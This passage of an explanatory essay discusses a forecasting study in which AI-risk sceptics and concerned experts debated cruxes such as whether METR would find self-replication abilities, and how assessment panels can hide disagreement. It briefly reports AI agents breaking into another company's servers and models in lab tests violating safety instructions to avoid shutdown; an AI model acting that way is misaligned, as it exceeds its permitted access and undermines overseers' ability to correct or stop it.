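The question about METR did most to bring people together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while no other question was best for more than seven. Even so, it would remove only about 5 percent of a typical pair's disagreement. One such pair began at 0.2 and 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the three abilities, the gap would *grow* to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Taking 22.2 percent as a compromise between their two forecasts of what METR would find:

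expected gap = 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from concerned people becoming less worried if nothing happens. Some of them said a positive finding would also reassure them, because it would show that evaluators could catch a dangerous model in time. A panel that asks members what would change their minds should also ask whether it would make them more or less concerned.

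The question of whether alignment researchers become more optimistic would push the groups furthest apart. If the researchers did not, the concerned group's median would rise to 32 percent, while the sceptics' median would stay the same either way. Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds.

### Why views moved so little

By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed. Debate had given them little new evidence, and people who have already considered an argument have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

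Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought it was more extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent, since many large animals died out after humans arrived.

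This affected how the two sides calculated the risk. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items, each with a probability of 50 percent. The sceptics' method puts the risk of extinction at about 3 percent, and the other method puts it at about 97 percent. Each list assumes that the outcome expected by the side that wrote it will happen unless everything on the list comes true. A panel can test for this assumption by having each side write the other side's list.

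There was also a limit to how far the sceptics could expect to revise their estimates. As in Hickman's example of the power-grid attack, an estimate has to equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by their probability, so someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher.

The result does not show that experts on AI risk never persuade one another. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed strongly, and 22 participants are too few to rank most of the questions reliably. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. When asked to imagine two escalating AI disasters by 2030, the concerned group put the later risk of catastrophe at 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought and at 17 percent after about an hour. The subtitle of the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*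 (2025), replaces "potential and pitfalls" with "limits".

The groups were closer on other questions. The sceptics saw a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88 percent chance. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 percent chance. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance.

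### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030, but one of those in the table already has an answer. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, which the sceptics had thought more likely than the concerned group did. Both groups' forecasts imply that this should hardly change their views of the risk. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. The United Nations panel notes that several systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but this also does little to settle the dispute, which was not mainly about mathematics.

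Recent events are relevant to the questions about control but don't settle them. In the July 2026 break-in, agents gained access to another company's servers, which bears on whether AI can acquire resources. The UN panel also reports that models in laboratory tests violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. But the question requires METR or a similar group to find all three abilities, including self-replication, in realistic conditions, and the break-in did not show that.

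Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The sceptics put the chance at 5 percent and the concerned group at 30 percent. Autonomous hacking is listed as a form of power-seeking, so the break-in seems to qualify. But people could argue at length about whether stopping a set of test runs counts as disabling a system.

The $6.3 billion Binance theft raises the same difficulty. The first of the two escalating disasters required only $1 billion of damage, but more than 80 percent of a group of judges would also have to believe that the event could not have happened without AI developed after 2022. Accounts of the theft conflict on that point. Although participants tried to write questions that facts would settle, some answers will still depend on a panel's standard of evidence. Mixed panels should therefore test each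 crux on a few invented events before adopting it, to see whether both sides would give the same answer.

### Signs that reconciliation has failed

A panel can follow every procedure and still publish a report that hides its members' disagreements. One common failure is that the strictest discipline gets a veto. If social scientists will sign only what documented harms support, the others may give way on every claim to get the report finished. The chair can check for this by recalculating every finding's grade without each discipline in turn. Suppose that leaving out the social scientists raises the grades of 14 of 20 findings, and leaving out any other discipline changes none. The social scientists may still be right about some of the 14, so the panel should first review those about systems too new to have a record of harm. A permissive discipline can also dominate, and leaving it out would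 then lower the grades.

Vague wording is harder to notice because everyone accepts it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The United Nations panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent could both sign that. Before approving a sentence, each member can privately write down what probability it conveys and what observation would prove it wrong. If their answers are far apart, the panel should publish the range or rewrite the sentence.

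Repeated citation can also make an argument look like data. The UN panel supports its statement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped" with *Corrigibility*, a 2015 theoretical paper on designing AI systems that accept correction. The statement may well be true, but a 2015 paper cannot show which methods exist in 2026. The same can happen to forecasts, as when one group's median guess of 20 percent becomes "a 20 percent risk" in another report. To catch this, a panel member who did not write the passage can trace each citation back to an observation or a premise and label it as a documented harm, a test result or an argument. If the citation rests on a premise, the panel must remove words such as "shows" and "found".

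The last failure is to read a missing test as a sign of safety. The UN panel says nothing about military AI because its mandate excludes the subject, so its silence is not evidence that military AI is safe. Gaps within a test are easier to miss. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a clean result in English is weak evidence of how a model behaves in Tigrinya. For every reassuring sentence, the assessment panel can ask which test would have revealed the danger, whether anyone ran it, and how often a dangerous system would have passed. If nobody ran such a test, the evidence profile should read "not tested" rather than "no evidence of harm".
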